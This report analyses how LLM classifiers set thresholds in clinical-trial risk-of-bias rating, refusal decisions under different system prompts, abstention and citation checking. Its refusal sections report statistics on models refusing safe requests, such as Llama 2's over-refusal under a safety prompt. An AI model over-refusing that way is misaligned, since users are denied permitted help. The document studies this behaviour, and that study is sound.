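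It is also doubtful that Claude discriminated any better. Its kappa in this domain was close to zero, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lopsided gold labels, and they consider accuracy more valid. Lopsided labels do depress kappa, but they also make high accuracy very easy to reach. Here 89% of the gold labels were "low", so a program that always answered "low" without reading the papers would have reached an accuracy of 0.89. If Claude used only "low" and "unclear", an accuracy of 0.8 with a kappa of zero would mean that it called about 88 trials in 100 low, and that it gave that label to trials with a gold label of "unclear" about as often as to the others. Claude may just have had a much more permissive threshold than the smaller models, which happened to suit these gold labels.

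## The same clinical-trial task with other models and reviewers

Li and colleagues tested a few models with optimised prompts against published ratings. Other groups gave similar tasks to other models, mostly with hand-written prompts. Some of these models were stricter than the reviewers, some were more lenient, and one used the middle label much less often than the reviewers did.

Most of these studies use RoB 2, which replaced the older Cochrane tool in 2019. It has five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, a reviewer answers several signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A flowchart converts the answers into low risk, some concerns or high risk. A trial is low risk overall only if it is low risk in all five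 domains.

"Some concerns" replaces "unclear" and means a level of risk between low and high, so it fits a model with two thresholds on a single scale better than "unclear" does. Missing information is now recorded as an answer to a signalling question, and the flowchart determines how much it affects the rating. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that "no information" and a definite answer could lead to the same domain rating.

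### Direction of error

The table below shows each model's agreement scores and the direction of its disagreements. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 2 on 100 trials in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*. Taneri (2025) had ChatGPT-4o rate 84 trials in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a customised GPT-4 on 36 trials from an earlier review in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*.

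Three studies tested newer models. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 100 trials with RoB 2 and another 100 with RoB 1. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which rated 29 trials twice. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings of 50 trials with the published ratings and with those of a panel of three reviewers who had not seen the published ratings.

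*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) used observational studies instead of clinical trials. GPT-5-mini rated the risk of bias in 128 studies of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, across eight domains. The labels were low, probably low, probably high and high, with no "unclear".

| Study | Model and material | Exact agreement; kappa | Direction of disagreement |
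|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, 100 trials | 41%; 0.22 | In 16 of 18 clashes between low and high, the model chose low |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o, 84 trials | 59%; 0.51 | Stricter on 20 trials, more lenient on 14 |
| Di Pumpo and colleagues | Custom GPT-4, 36 trials | 47%; 0.05 | Rated 5 trials high, against 9 in the gold labels |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models, 100 trials (RoB 2) | Kappa 0.06 to 0.13 | Rated high: o3 29, DeepSeek 26, Grok 13, Gemini 2; gold labels 20 |
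| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high, 29 trials rated twice | 79%, then 86%, with two labels | Stricter on 9 of 58 overall ratings, more lenient on 1 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3, 50 trials, published ratings | 36%; 0.14 | Stricter on 26 trials, more lenient on 6 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | The same, masked panel | 46%; 0.23 | Stricter on 18 trials, more lenient on 9 |
| Adam and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, 128 studies | 64.5%; 0.199 | Stricter on 327 of 1,003 domain ratings, more lenient on 29 |

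These results don't suggest that LLMs are conservative in general. The best evidence against that comes from Nyrhi and colleagues, because their four models rated the same trials with the same basic prompt. The counts in the table follow from the published sensitivities and predictive values. ChatGPT o3 rated about 29 trials "high", and Gemini Flash 2.0 rated about two. Gemini also missed 53% of the trials that the reviewers rated "some concerns" or "high", while the other three models missed 2% to 6%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the model. Reasoning ability doesn't seem to explain the difference, since DeepSeek v3, which is not a reasoning model, was nearly as strict as o3.

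Claude 2 made some clearly permissive errors. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues reread the 18 domain ratings where either Claude or the Cochrane reviewers chose low risk and the other chose high. They preferred "some concerns" in 12, the Cochrane rating in six and Claude's rating in none. In milder disagreements about randomisation, Claude often assumed that investigators had concealed the allocation properly where the Cochrane reviewers noted missing information, which is the opposite of the strict rule in the GEPA prompts. But Claude was sometimes stricter on blinding, giving "some concerns" to open-label trials where the Cochrane reviewers thought the lack of blinding had done no harm.

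Taneri's headline figures, 53% sensitivity for high-risk trials and 99% specificity for low-risk ones, also look permissive, but the calculation apparently treated the model's labels as the gold labels. The counts in the paper show that ChatGPT-4o caught 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane authors rated high-risk, or 78%. The published 53% is 21 divided by the 40 trials that the model rated high-risk. With the Cochrane ratings as gold labels, specificity for low risk is 90%.

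ChatGPT-4o hedged less than the reviewers, rating 32 trials "some concerns" compared with their 52. It was not simply permissive, because it rated 19 of those 52 trials "high" and eight "low". This may not generalise, because 60 of the 84 trials came from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease.

By contrast, the custom GPT-4 chose "some concerns" more often than the researchers did (85 times against 63, across all 216 domain and overall ratings). It gave fewer low ratings (119 against 129) and half as many high ones (12 against 24). Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that the model may favour the middle of a scale, though the differences were not statistically significant.

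GPT-5-mini comes closest to the pattern that Li and colleagues describe. Adam and colleagues gave it the passages that human reviewers had selected, so failure to find the relevant text can't explain most of its strict ratings. In about 40% of conflicts, on average across domains, it gave a worse rating because information was missing. For selective reporting, 52 of 54 near misses, such as "probably low" instead of "low", were due to the lack of an explicit protocol. For blinding, it mostly marked down studies whose outcomes were unlikely to depend on blinding. The GEPA prompts also encouraged this error.

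### Why five domains make a model look stricter

The results from Lai, Lin and Liu show how RoB 2 can make a slightly permissive model look strict. They call their model "conservative" because it missed many domain ratings of "some concerns" or "high", which this report calls permissive. In their published counts for both runs combined, the model answered "low" for 180 of the 228 domain ratings that should have been "low" (79%) and for 26 of the 62 that should not (42%), which gives a criterion of about −0.30. Yet its overall ratings were too strict nine times and too lenient only once.

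The rule for combining domains probably explains much of this reversal. One false alarm about bias in any domain is enough to deny a trial a low overall rating, while a false clearance matters only if no other domain raises a concern. If a model clears each domain that deserves it 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it clears all five with a probability of 0.79⁵, or about 0.31. The true figure is likely higher because errors cluster in the same trials. Overall ratings therefore exaggerate a model's strictness, and the same rule affects human reviewers.

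Some of the domain errors occurred because the model read the text narrowly. It gave "some concerns" when a report lacked the term "allocation concealment", while reviewers inferred low risk from phrases such as "centralized randomization". Lai, Lin and Liu classed 55 of the 74 domain disagreements as differences of judgement and 19 as differences in the information extracted.

### Prompt wording and the final label

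*ChatGPT for assessing risk of bias of randomized trials* (Pitre, Jassal and colleagues, 2023) tested three ChatGPT-4 prompts on 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.11 with minimal instructions, 0.16 with extensive ones and 0.17 with a prompt the researchers had refined to get the best judgements. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so wording made no clear difference to agreement. However, the prompts differed less than these descriptions suggest, because all three came with the full RoB 2 guidance document.

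Claude 2 gave a similar result. A short prompt with little of the official guidance reached 47% agreement on the overall rating, compared with 41% for the detailed prompt, but its kappa was slightly lower (0.19 against 0.22). Kappa does not measure the threshold, so neither result rules out an effect on it.

Separating the answers from the final label had a larger effect. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the signalling questions and then rate each domain. Its answers matched the human reviewers' on 83% of the questions, but it often chose "some concerns" instead of following the flowchart. The researchers then applied the flowchart to Claude's answers in a spreadsheet.

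The biggest improvement was in agreement with the reviewers on deviations from the intended treatment, which rose from 55% to 95% in the 20 trials where the question was whether patients had adhered to the treatment. The reviewers had rated 19 of these trials "high", so Claude had usually found enough to justify that rating and then hedged. Hedging made Claude too lenient here, and removing it didn't require changing how Claude read the trials.

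### A masked panel and the published ratings

Most of these comparisons depend on the published ratings having a sensible threshold. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with their masked panel. The counts below are of overall ratings for the same 50 trials.

| Rater | Low | Some concerns | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reviews | 28 (56%) | 16 (32%) | 6 (12%) |
| Masked panel | 15 (30%) | 24 (48%) | 11 (22%) |
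| ChatGPT-o3 | 12 (24%) | 21 (42%) | 17 (34%) |

If the published ratings are the gold labels, ChatGPT-o3 cleared nine of the 28 deserving trials and three of the 22 others, for a criterion of 0.78. The human panel cleared 12 of the 28 and three of the 22, for a criterion of 0.64, which makes it almost as conservative as the model. On a scale from 0 (low) to 2 (high), the panel's average rating was 0.36 above the published one and the model's was 0.54 above it. Careful humans would therefore show about two-thirds of the model's apparent strictness.

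The other third, a difference of 0.18 between the model and the panel, was not statistically significant. The model chose "some concerns" slightly less often than the panel, so the difference wasn't excess hedging either. Of the 24 trials the panel rated "some concerns", the model rated ten high and only three low.

The panel cleared 15 of the 50 trials. The model cleared nearly as many, but only seven of the panel's 15 were among them, and its criterion against the panel is 0.58. A rater who clears few trials, and often different ones from the panel, will have low hit and false-alarm rates and therefore a positive criterion, even without being much stricter than the panel overall.

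Gandhi and colleagues suspect that their prompt caused much of the strictness. They instructed the model to judge only what the report contained, without speculation, which may have made it less likely to look up trial registries online. The panel did check registries, and this could explain some of the 11 trials where the panel rated the risk of selective reporting low and the model did not. But the largest gap in high-risk ratings was in randomisation, where the model gave nine and the panel gave three, and registries are less likely to settle that question. The researchers tried only one prompt, so its effect is untested.

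Nyrhi and colleagues tested whether missing protocols explained their models' errors. When a trial's protocol was unavailable, they replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the published rating and recalculated the overall rating. Kappa for o3 stayed at about 0.05. They concluded that strict classification mattered more than the missing protocols.

The panel is also an imperfect standard, because its three members wrote the paper and agreed on only 70% of the overall ratings before reaching consensus. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors may rate trials leniently to make their conclusions look stronger, but the paper's data cannot show whether this is the motive.

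### How far human ratings can serve as gold labels

Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, argues that disagreement with published ratings may come from noise in the ratings themselves. The letter cites a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues, in which four experienced reviewers independently rated 70 trials on unrelated topics using RoB 2 and reached a kappa of only 0.16. Claude 2's kappa of 0.22 against Cochrane ratings looks less poor by comparison, although the two studies used different versions of kappa.

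Low reliability by itself doesn't show that the gold labels are lenient. If reviewers err equally in both directions, their errors lower the model's measured hit rate and raise its false-alarm rate, which reduces d′ but may leave the criterion about where it was. When one label dominates, random errors can still make most disagreements run in the same direction. For example, if nearly every gold label is "low", nearly every disagreement will make the model look stricter.

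The low kappa reflects different standards as well as careless reading. According to Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, Minozzi and colleagues later had four reviewers write shared instructions for a single topic, and kappa rose from −0.15 in a pilot to 0.42. The three reviewers in the study by Huang and colleagues trained together and reached 0.57 on the overall rating for trials assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment. Teams can agree fairly well once they share a threshold, but published ratings collected from many reviews reflect many thresholds.

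Huang and colleagues found that their reviewers and Cochrane authors rated the risk of bias in some of the same trials differently. The reviewers rated 46 trials and reached consensus, and the researchers used six to develop the prompt and 40 for the comparison. Of those 40, Cochrane authors rated 32 low risk on measurement of the outcome, while the reviewers rated 20 low. On randomisation, Cochrane authors rated 26 low and the reviewers 22. The reviewers were more lenient on selective reporting, with 22 low ratings to Cochrane's 18.

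Some of these differences came from explicit choices. In one case, Cochrane authors assumed adequate concealment because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the study. When patients reported their own outcomes, some Cochrane authors accepted that the assessors were blinded, while the reviewers counted the patients' knowledge of their treatment as a possible source of bias. A model that follows the reviewers' rule will look conservative compared with the Cochrane ratings even if it applies the rule perfectly. The reviewers also read only the main text, so they may have missed details in protocols and appendices.

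The same answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average accuracy across the domains of 65% against the Cochrane ratings and 74% against the reviewers' assessments. The choice of gold labels can therefore change a model's measured accuracy by nine percentage points. The higher figure doesn't prove that the reviewers were right, because the researchers had refined the prompt on six of the reviewers' assessments, and both the reviewers and the model worked from the main text.

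Adam and colleagues had an expert re-examine the 85 ratings where GPT-5-mini and the humans disagreed about whether risk was on the low or high side. The expert supported the humans in 40 cases, the model in 26 and a rating between the two in 19. The expert sided with the humans in all six disputes over blinding, so the model's strictness there looks like a real error. On selection bias, the expert supported the humans 11 times and the model 10 times. The expert saw both sides' reasons, which may have influenced the result.

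### High agreement with a low kappa

GPT-5-mini's scores seem to contradict each other. It matched the human consensus in 64.5% of ratings, but its kappa was 0.199, which counts as poor. Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance, was 0.882, or "almost perfect".

Kappa is low mainly because most of the labels are "low". The consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings (92%), and GPT-5-mini chose "low" about 63% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would both choose "low" in 0.92 × 0.63 = 58% of cases, and matches on the other labels would bring chance agreement to about 60%. Observed agreement was 64.5%, so ordinary kappa is about (0.645 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.11. The published 0.199 is higher because Adam and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

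The two human reviewers had the same problem. They agreed with each other on 81.2% of ratings, far more often than GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus, but their weighted kappa was only 0.138. Someone who looked only at kappa could conclude that the model was more reliable than the humans.

AC2 also gives partial credit, but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC2 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = [T / q(q − 1)] Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

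Here pₐ is the agreement after partial credit, q is the number of labels, T is the sum of all the weights in the credit table, and πₖ is the share of ratings with label k, averaged over the two raters. When both raters choose one label almost every time, πₖ(1 − πₖ) is close to zero for every label, so AC2 subtracts very little for chance, while kappa subtracts almost all of the agreement. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, chose AC2 because uneven label frequencies can badly distort kappa.

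Because AC2 makes only a small correction for chance, it can be high even for an uninformed rater. Suppose someone rated every PFAS study "low" without reading it. With Vidor and colleagues' weights for four labels, a rating that is one step off gets about 0.83 credit and a rating that is two steps off gets 0.50. The agreement after partial credit would be (924 + 0.83 × 58 + 0.50 × 25) / 1,007 = 0.98. Chance agreement would be about 0.07, so AC2 would also be about 0.98. That is higher than GPT-5-mini's score and about equal to the first human reviewer's 0.975 against the consensus. Kappa would be zero, which better reflects that the rater knows nothing about the studies.

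AC2 can also hide hedging because it gives partial credit for near misses. Google's Gemini-3 matched only 50.7% of the consensus labels exactly, but its AC2 was 0.891, slightly above GPT-5-mini's, because more of its errors were near misses. A model could change many ratings from "low" to "probably low" with little effect on its AC2.

When labels are this unequal, raw counts can also mislead about the direction of error. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the humans 327 times and more lenient 29 times, but no rating can be more lenient than "low", so only 83 ratings left room for a lenient error. The model was too lenient in 35% of those 83, and too strict in 34% of the 924 ratings where the consensus was "low".

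Counting only "low" as permissive gives a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate between 0.23 and 0.35, so the criterion is close to zero. Counting "probably low" as well gives a hit rate of 0.92, a false-alarm rate of 0.40 and a permissive criterion of about −0.59, though this result depends on only 25 ratings of "probably high". GPT-5-mini still chose "low" much less often than the reviewers did, but a model with a neutral threshold and modest discriminability would do the same on any material where nearly every study deserves "low".

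## System prompts and the decision to refuse

The clinical-trial studies rarely changed the prompt while holding the model and the trials fixed, and the few that did reported agreement rather than thresholds. Experiments on refusals fill part of this gap. A chatbot deciding whether to answer or decline a request is classifying it, and answering corresponds to the permissive label. Researchers can keep the requests the same and vary only the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The parallel is imperfect because a refusal is a definite decision, more like "high risk" than "unclear". The closest match to "unclear" is a reply that asks the user what they mean.

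An early experiment by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) shows how much a system prompt can affect refusals. For *XSTest*, they wrote 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person. They ran two models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. The table gives the models' rates of full refusal, with d′ and c calculated from those rates. Here and in the figures that follow, refusal counts as the positive answer, so a lower c means more refusals, the reverse of the convention used for trial ratings.

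| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.46 | 0.08 |

For Llama 2, the system prompt changed little besides the threshold. It made the model refuse 60 more safe requests and only four more unsafe ones. That trade is worthwhile only if answering an unsafe request is at least 15 times as bad as refusing a safe one.

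Mistral's threshold moved even further, but its d′ also rose by about 0.8. Mistral AI had released this model without moderation, so the guardrail prompt may have led it to base refusals on a distinction it could already make. The size of the increase is uncertain because the model refused only two safe requests without the prompt. Still, a system prompt can apparently improve discriminability in a model that otherwise answers almost everything.

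### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a much larger version of this experiment on 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- **Answer:** help directly when the request is safe.
- **Refuse:** put preventing harm first.
- **Clarify:** resolve ambiguity before answering.
- **Evidence:** answer only as far as the available information allows.
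- **Safe Help:** offer a harmless version of an unsafe request.
- **Transform:** analyse or translate harmful text without acting on it.
- **Hierarchy:** follow the developer's instructions over the user's.
- **Source Isolation:** ignore instructions inside quoted or retrieved text.

Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts gave only the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts specified when to apply it, and explicit prompts with a fallback added instructions for other or doubtful cases. With three wordings at each level, there were 72 system prompts in total, plus a condition with no system prompt.

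The requests came from three public test sets: 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, XSTest's 450 safe and unsafe requests, and 2,520 IHEval tasks that test whether a model follows the right instructions, including when instructions conflict. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c from HarmBench and XSTest only.

Prompt family affected the threshold (c) more than discriminability (d′). Its partial η², the share of variation it explains after setting aside the other factors, was .286 for c and .080 for d′. Average c ranged from .302 under Refuse prompts to .553 under Answer prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts.

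The two values of partial η² somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Random error in the hit and false-alarm rates affects d′ about twice as much as c, which makes any effect on d′ harder to detect. The largest gap in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is 0.21, between Answer prompts (2.46) and Evidence prompts (2.25). A gap of that size would move z(H) and z(FA) by about 0.1 each in opposite directions, while the change in threshold moves both by 0.25 in the same direction. By this measure, the effect on the threshold is a little over twice as large.

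The effect is also modest in practice. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, going from the Answer average to the Refuse average would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The published test statistics imply that differences between models account for about 40 times as much variation in c as prompt family does, although this may be partly because the models did not all receive the same requests.

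Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *AOR-Bench* reports that safety prompts generally raised refusal rates in models that take audio input, while helpfulness prompts tended to lower them. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a labelling task, models included more records when the prompt favoured inclusion more strongly.

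### Scoring a reply as a refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, to sort each reply into one of six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, hierarchy preservation or source isolation. They gave the judge only the reply. This kept it from guessing which prompt had produced the reply, but it also could not check whether the reply suited the request.

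The judge's labels agreed well across three versions of its prompt (κ = .747), but this doesn't show that they were accurate. One human rater labelled 105 replies and agreed with the final automated label on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreements were over the 27 replies that the rater labelled as safe help, where the judge gave the same label to only five.

That figure is a smaller problem for the threshold results than it looks, because d′ and c depend only on whether a reply counts as a refusal. The most common disagreement was between safe help and compliance, which doesn't affect either measure. The published breakdown implies that the rater and the judge agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in at least 91 of the 105 cases. However, all 105 replies came from the three proprietary models, so the check doesn't cover the ten open-weight models that produced most of the data.

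The binary scoring is a bigger problem because it counts clarification and safe help as failures to refuse, just like full compliance. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon and suggests a museum instead has handled the request safely, but its response is scored as a miss. A prompt can therefore change c by changing how a model declines, without changing how many harmful requests it fulfils. This might also explain why Clarify prompts had a fairly low d′ (2.28), since answering an unsafe request with a question is also scored as a miss.

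The three proprietary models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each contributed only 28 to 30 XSTest requests to this analysis. Eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were unsafe, so changing the decision on one of them moves the hit rate by 12.5 points. Comparisons of d′ between these models and the others therefore mean little. The main result doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, partial η² for prompt family was .360 for c and .063 for d′.

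The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies equally for safe and unsafe requests. That assumption failed when Cacioli tested it on factual questions, so some of the small changes in d′ may really be changes in threshold, or the reverse.

### What the fallback sentences did

The more precisely a prompt specified its policy, the more readily models refused:

| Clarity | c | d′ | Replies that refused | Replies that asked for clarification |
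|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | .506 | 2.36 | 14.5% | 34.4% |
| Explicit | .435 | 2.35 | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Explicit with fallback | .363 | 2.41 | 17.4% | 35.1% |

All three differences in c were statistically significant, but none of the differences in d′ was. In 12 of the 13 models, c was lower with a fallback than with a vague prompt. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the full drop in c from .506 to .363 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 76% to 80%, and of safe ones from 4.4% to 5.9%. Roughly half of the drop in c came when the prompts became explicit, and the rest came when the fallback sentences were added.

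This supports the suspicion that extra instructions can make a classifier more cautious without making it better at telling items apart. It does not test "when in doubt, answer unclear", however, because the fallback sentences gave different instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth give "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default" as an example, but none of the 24 fallback prompts they print contains that instruction. Fourteen of them call for a clarifying question in some cases, and those in the Refuse family even include a warning against refusing harmless analysis.

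Refusals may have risen simply because some of the fallback prompts in the Answer, Transform and Evidence families directly tell the model to refuse harmful requests, while the explicit prompts never do. The added text changed the instructions for clear cases as well as doubtful ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a default from the effect of mentioning refusal.

Adding the fallback changed c by an average of 0.07, while the models that Li and colleagues tested had criteria of about 1 in several domains of the clinical-trial task. An average effect of this size would explain very little of that caution. Individual prompts can have much larger effects, as the system prompts for Llama 2 and Mistral did, so the GEPA prompts could still be responsible. Settling whether they are would require a run with the fallback removed.

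### Naming a way out

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) comes closer to testing the instruction that matters for hedged labels. Moon asked 12 versions of four small open models 500 short factual questions. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeded the threshold t. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

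At a threshold of 0.75, the line offering the option to abstain raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The models responded strongly to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the stated penalty for an error.

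Abstention was already at 93% when the threshold was 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But Moon found four other models whose abstention rates stayed between 38% and 66%, and those rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Many of the abstentions were also unwarranted at the lowest threshold. Moon collected each model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted these estimates using the known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The models that received the "I abstain" line answered only 7%, which was far too conservative given the stated penalties.

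*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a task closer to three-label classification. Three models judged whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every item had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the third option was the irrelevant word "Cerulean", one model still chose it "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

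When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the items they had previously abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the abstentions reflect bias rather than inability. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the same models averaged about 79% on all the items, which means they had abstained more often on the harder ones. At 66% accuracy, "Unknown" is the better answer if a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless hedge. The prompt did not specify how to weigh these errors, so the models had no basis for setting that threshold.

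Models don't always choose a hedged option often when they have one, though. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the models that Ling and colleagues tested chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) reports that three models classifying software-project data used an "unclear" label for 9%, 2% and 1% of items. On medical questions, the models in *CLEAR* (2026) seldom chose "I don't know", and only four of 17 shifted towards it as expected.

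The effect of a fallback instruction also depends on its exact wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), telling Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated confidence had almost no effect until that threshold reached 80%. The researchers then wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

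These results suggest checking the list of labels as well as the fallback sentence when a classifier hedges too often. The GEPA prompt for sequence generation also defines "Unclear" and gives an example of it, so deleting the fallback instruction alone might change little. Narrowing the label's definition may work better, as it did in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026). The model in that study sorted statements that claim credit, and it overused a fallback class called "Descriptive". It found 41 of the 50 statements that belonged there, but applied the label to about 70. A revised rule said that language about the future did not by itself make a statement descriptive. The model then labeled fewer substantive statements "Descriptive" but missed more of the statements that did belong there, and the average score across all classes (macro F1) rose from .651 to .679.

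### Clarifying questions as hedges

Models can also hedge by asking a question. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that clarification rose from 32.3% of replies under the other seven prompt families to 47.4% under Clarify prompts. This was the largest absolute increase that any family produced in the behaviour it targeted. More than half of the replies under Clarify prompts still didn't ask for clarification, so the prompt didn't fully determine the behaviour.

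The starting figure of 32.3% is surprisingly high, given that *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask clarifying questions in ordinary question answering, even when they recognise an ambiguity. The difference may come from the test items, because three-quarters of those behind the figure are from IHEval, which was not designed to contain ambiguous requests. Some of it may also come from the judge. In the human check, the judge labelled as clarification 14 of the 15 replies that the rater had, but also two replies that had already answered the request.

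The increase doesn't show whether the extra questions were useful. A good clarification prompt should produce more questions about ambiguous requests without many more about clear ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures this by subtracting the rate of questions on clear requests from the rate on ambiguous ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth give only the overall rate, so their models might have become better at spotting ambiguity or just more likely to ask about any request.

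Some evidence suggests that a model can ask for clarification on roughly the right items. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini tended to ask on harder items. Without the option to ask, its accuracy on those items was 71%, compared with 91% overall. It would still have answered most of them correctly, so whether asking was worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a question.

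## Prompt revision in citation checking, misuse detection and abstract screening

A revised prompt can improve a classifier's discriminability, or it can only move the threshold and exchange one kind of error for the other. Telling these apart requires comparing results from the starting and revised prompts. Li and colleagues did not publish the starting prompt's results for their clinical-trial task, but work on other tasks includes this comparison.

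### Citation checking and the UNCERTAIN verdict

Some conferences now screen submissions for references to papers that don't exist. To compare tools that do this, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references in *HALLMARK*. The real ones come mainly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the fabricated ones are copies of real references altered to have a false identifier, another paper's authors or a title that is a word or two off.

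The citation-checking prompt asks the model to label a reference VALID, HALLUCINATED or UNCERTAIN. It defines 14 ways in which a reference can be hallucinated but doesn't define UNCERTAIN. No reference has UNCERTAIN as its gold label, so here the label can only mean that the model isn't sure enough to choose one of the other two.

"Valid" is the permissive label, so H is the share of real references the model accepts, and FA is the share of fabricated references it accepts. Kim and colleagues instead report the detection rate (1 − FA) and the rate of false flags on real references (1 − H).

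When an LLM answers UNCERTAIN, they leave that reference out of both rates. This can make a tool that abstains on hard cases look better than it is. Their own program, bibtex-updater, which looks references up in databases, abstained on 154 of 1,119, so the scoring rule can make a substantial difference.

| Treatment of the 154 abstentions | Detection rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
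| Counted as valid | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as hallucinated | 98.7% | 14.0% |

These rates imply that roughly 100 of the 154 references were fabricated. Someone who accepted every reference the program didn't flag would let through 18% of the fabrications, although a reader of the first row would expect less than 1%. The main results count the program's abstentions as valid but exclude the LLMs' abstentions, which favours the LLMs. The advantage is small in the main test, where every LLM gave a verdict on at least about 97% of references.

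On a second test set, failed connections turned 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 verdicts into UNCERTAIN. Its rate of false flags was 31.9% on that set, compared with 62.3% on the first, and Kim and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement to the missing answers. Readers can notice this only if a paper reports coverage next to the error rates.

The gold labels also needed correcting. An audit found that 27 references in the main test set were real papers wrongly labelled as hallucinated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged eight, and the original labels would have counted those flags as correct. Asking more models wouldn't have fixed this, because when three LLMs voted on 52 such papers, the majority was right about only 33%.

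Some of the remaining labels depend on how "hallucinated" is defined. About 27% of the "hallucinated" references in the second test set cite a real work with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML, a large conference, doesn't count a wrong venue as a hallucination in its 2026 instructions, while ICLR, another large conference, describes hallucinated references in a way that includes egregiously wrong details. The same flag could therefore be correct at ICLR but a false accusation at ICML.

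### Four wordings of the same prompt

Kim and colleagues also ran four versions of their prompt on 150 references. One version dropped the list of 14 faults, one encouraged abstention and one compressed the instructions. The table gives the criterion and then d′, calculated from the published rates. A higher criterion means the model accepts fewer references.

| Model | Default | No list of faults | Abstention encouraged | Compressed |
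|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08; 2.50 | −0.31; 1.93 | −0.87; 2.60 | −0.37; 2.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78; 1.16 | 0.32; 1.05 | 0.08; 1.52 | −0.11; 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.62; 0.68 | 1.14; 0.81 | 0.69; 0.88 | 0.83; 0.79 |
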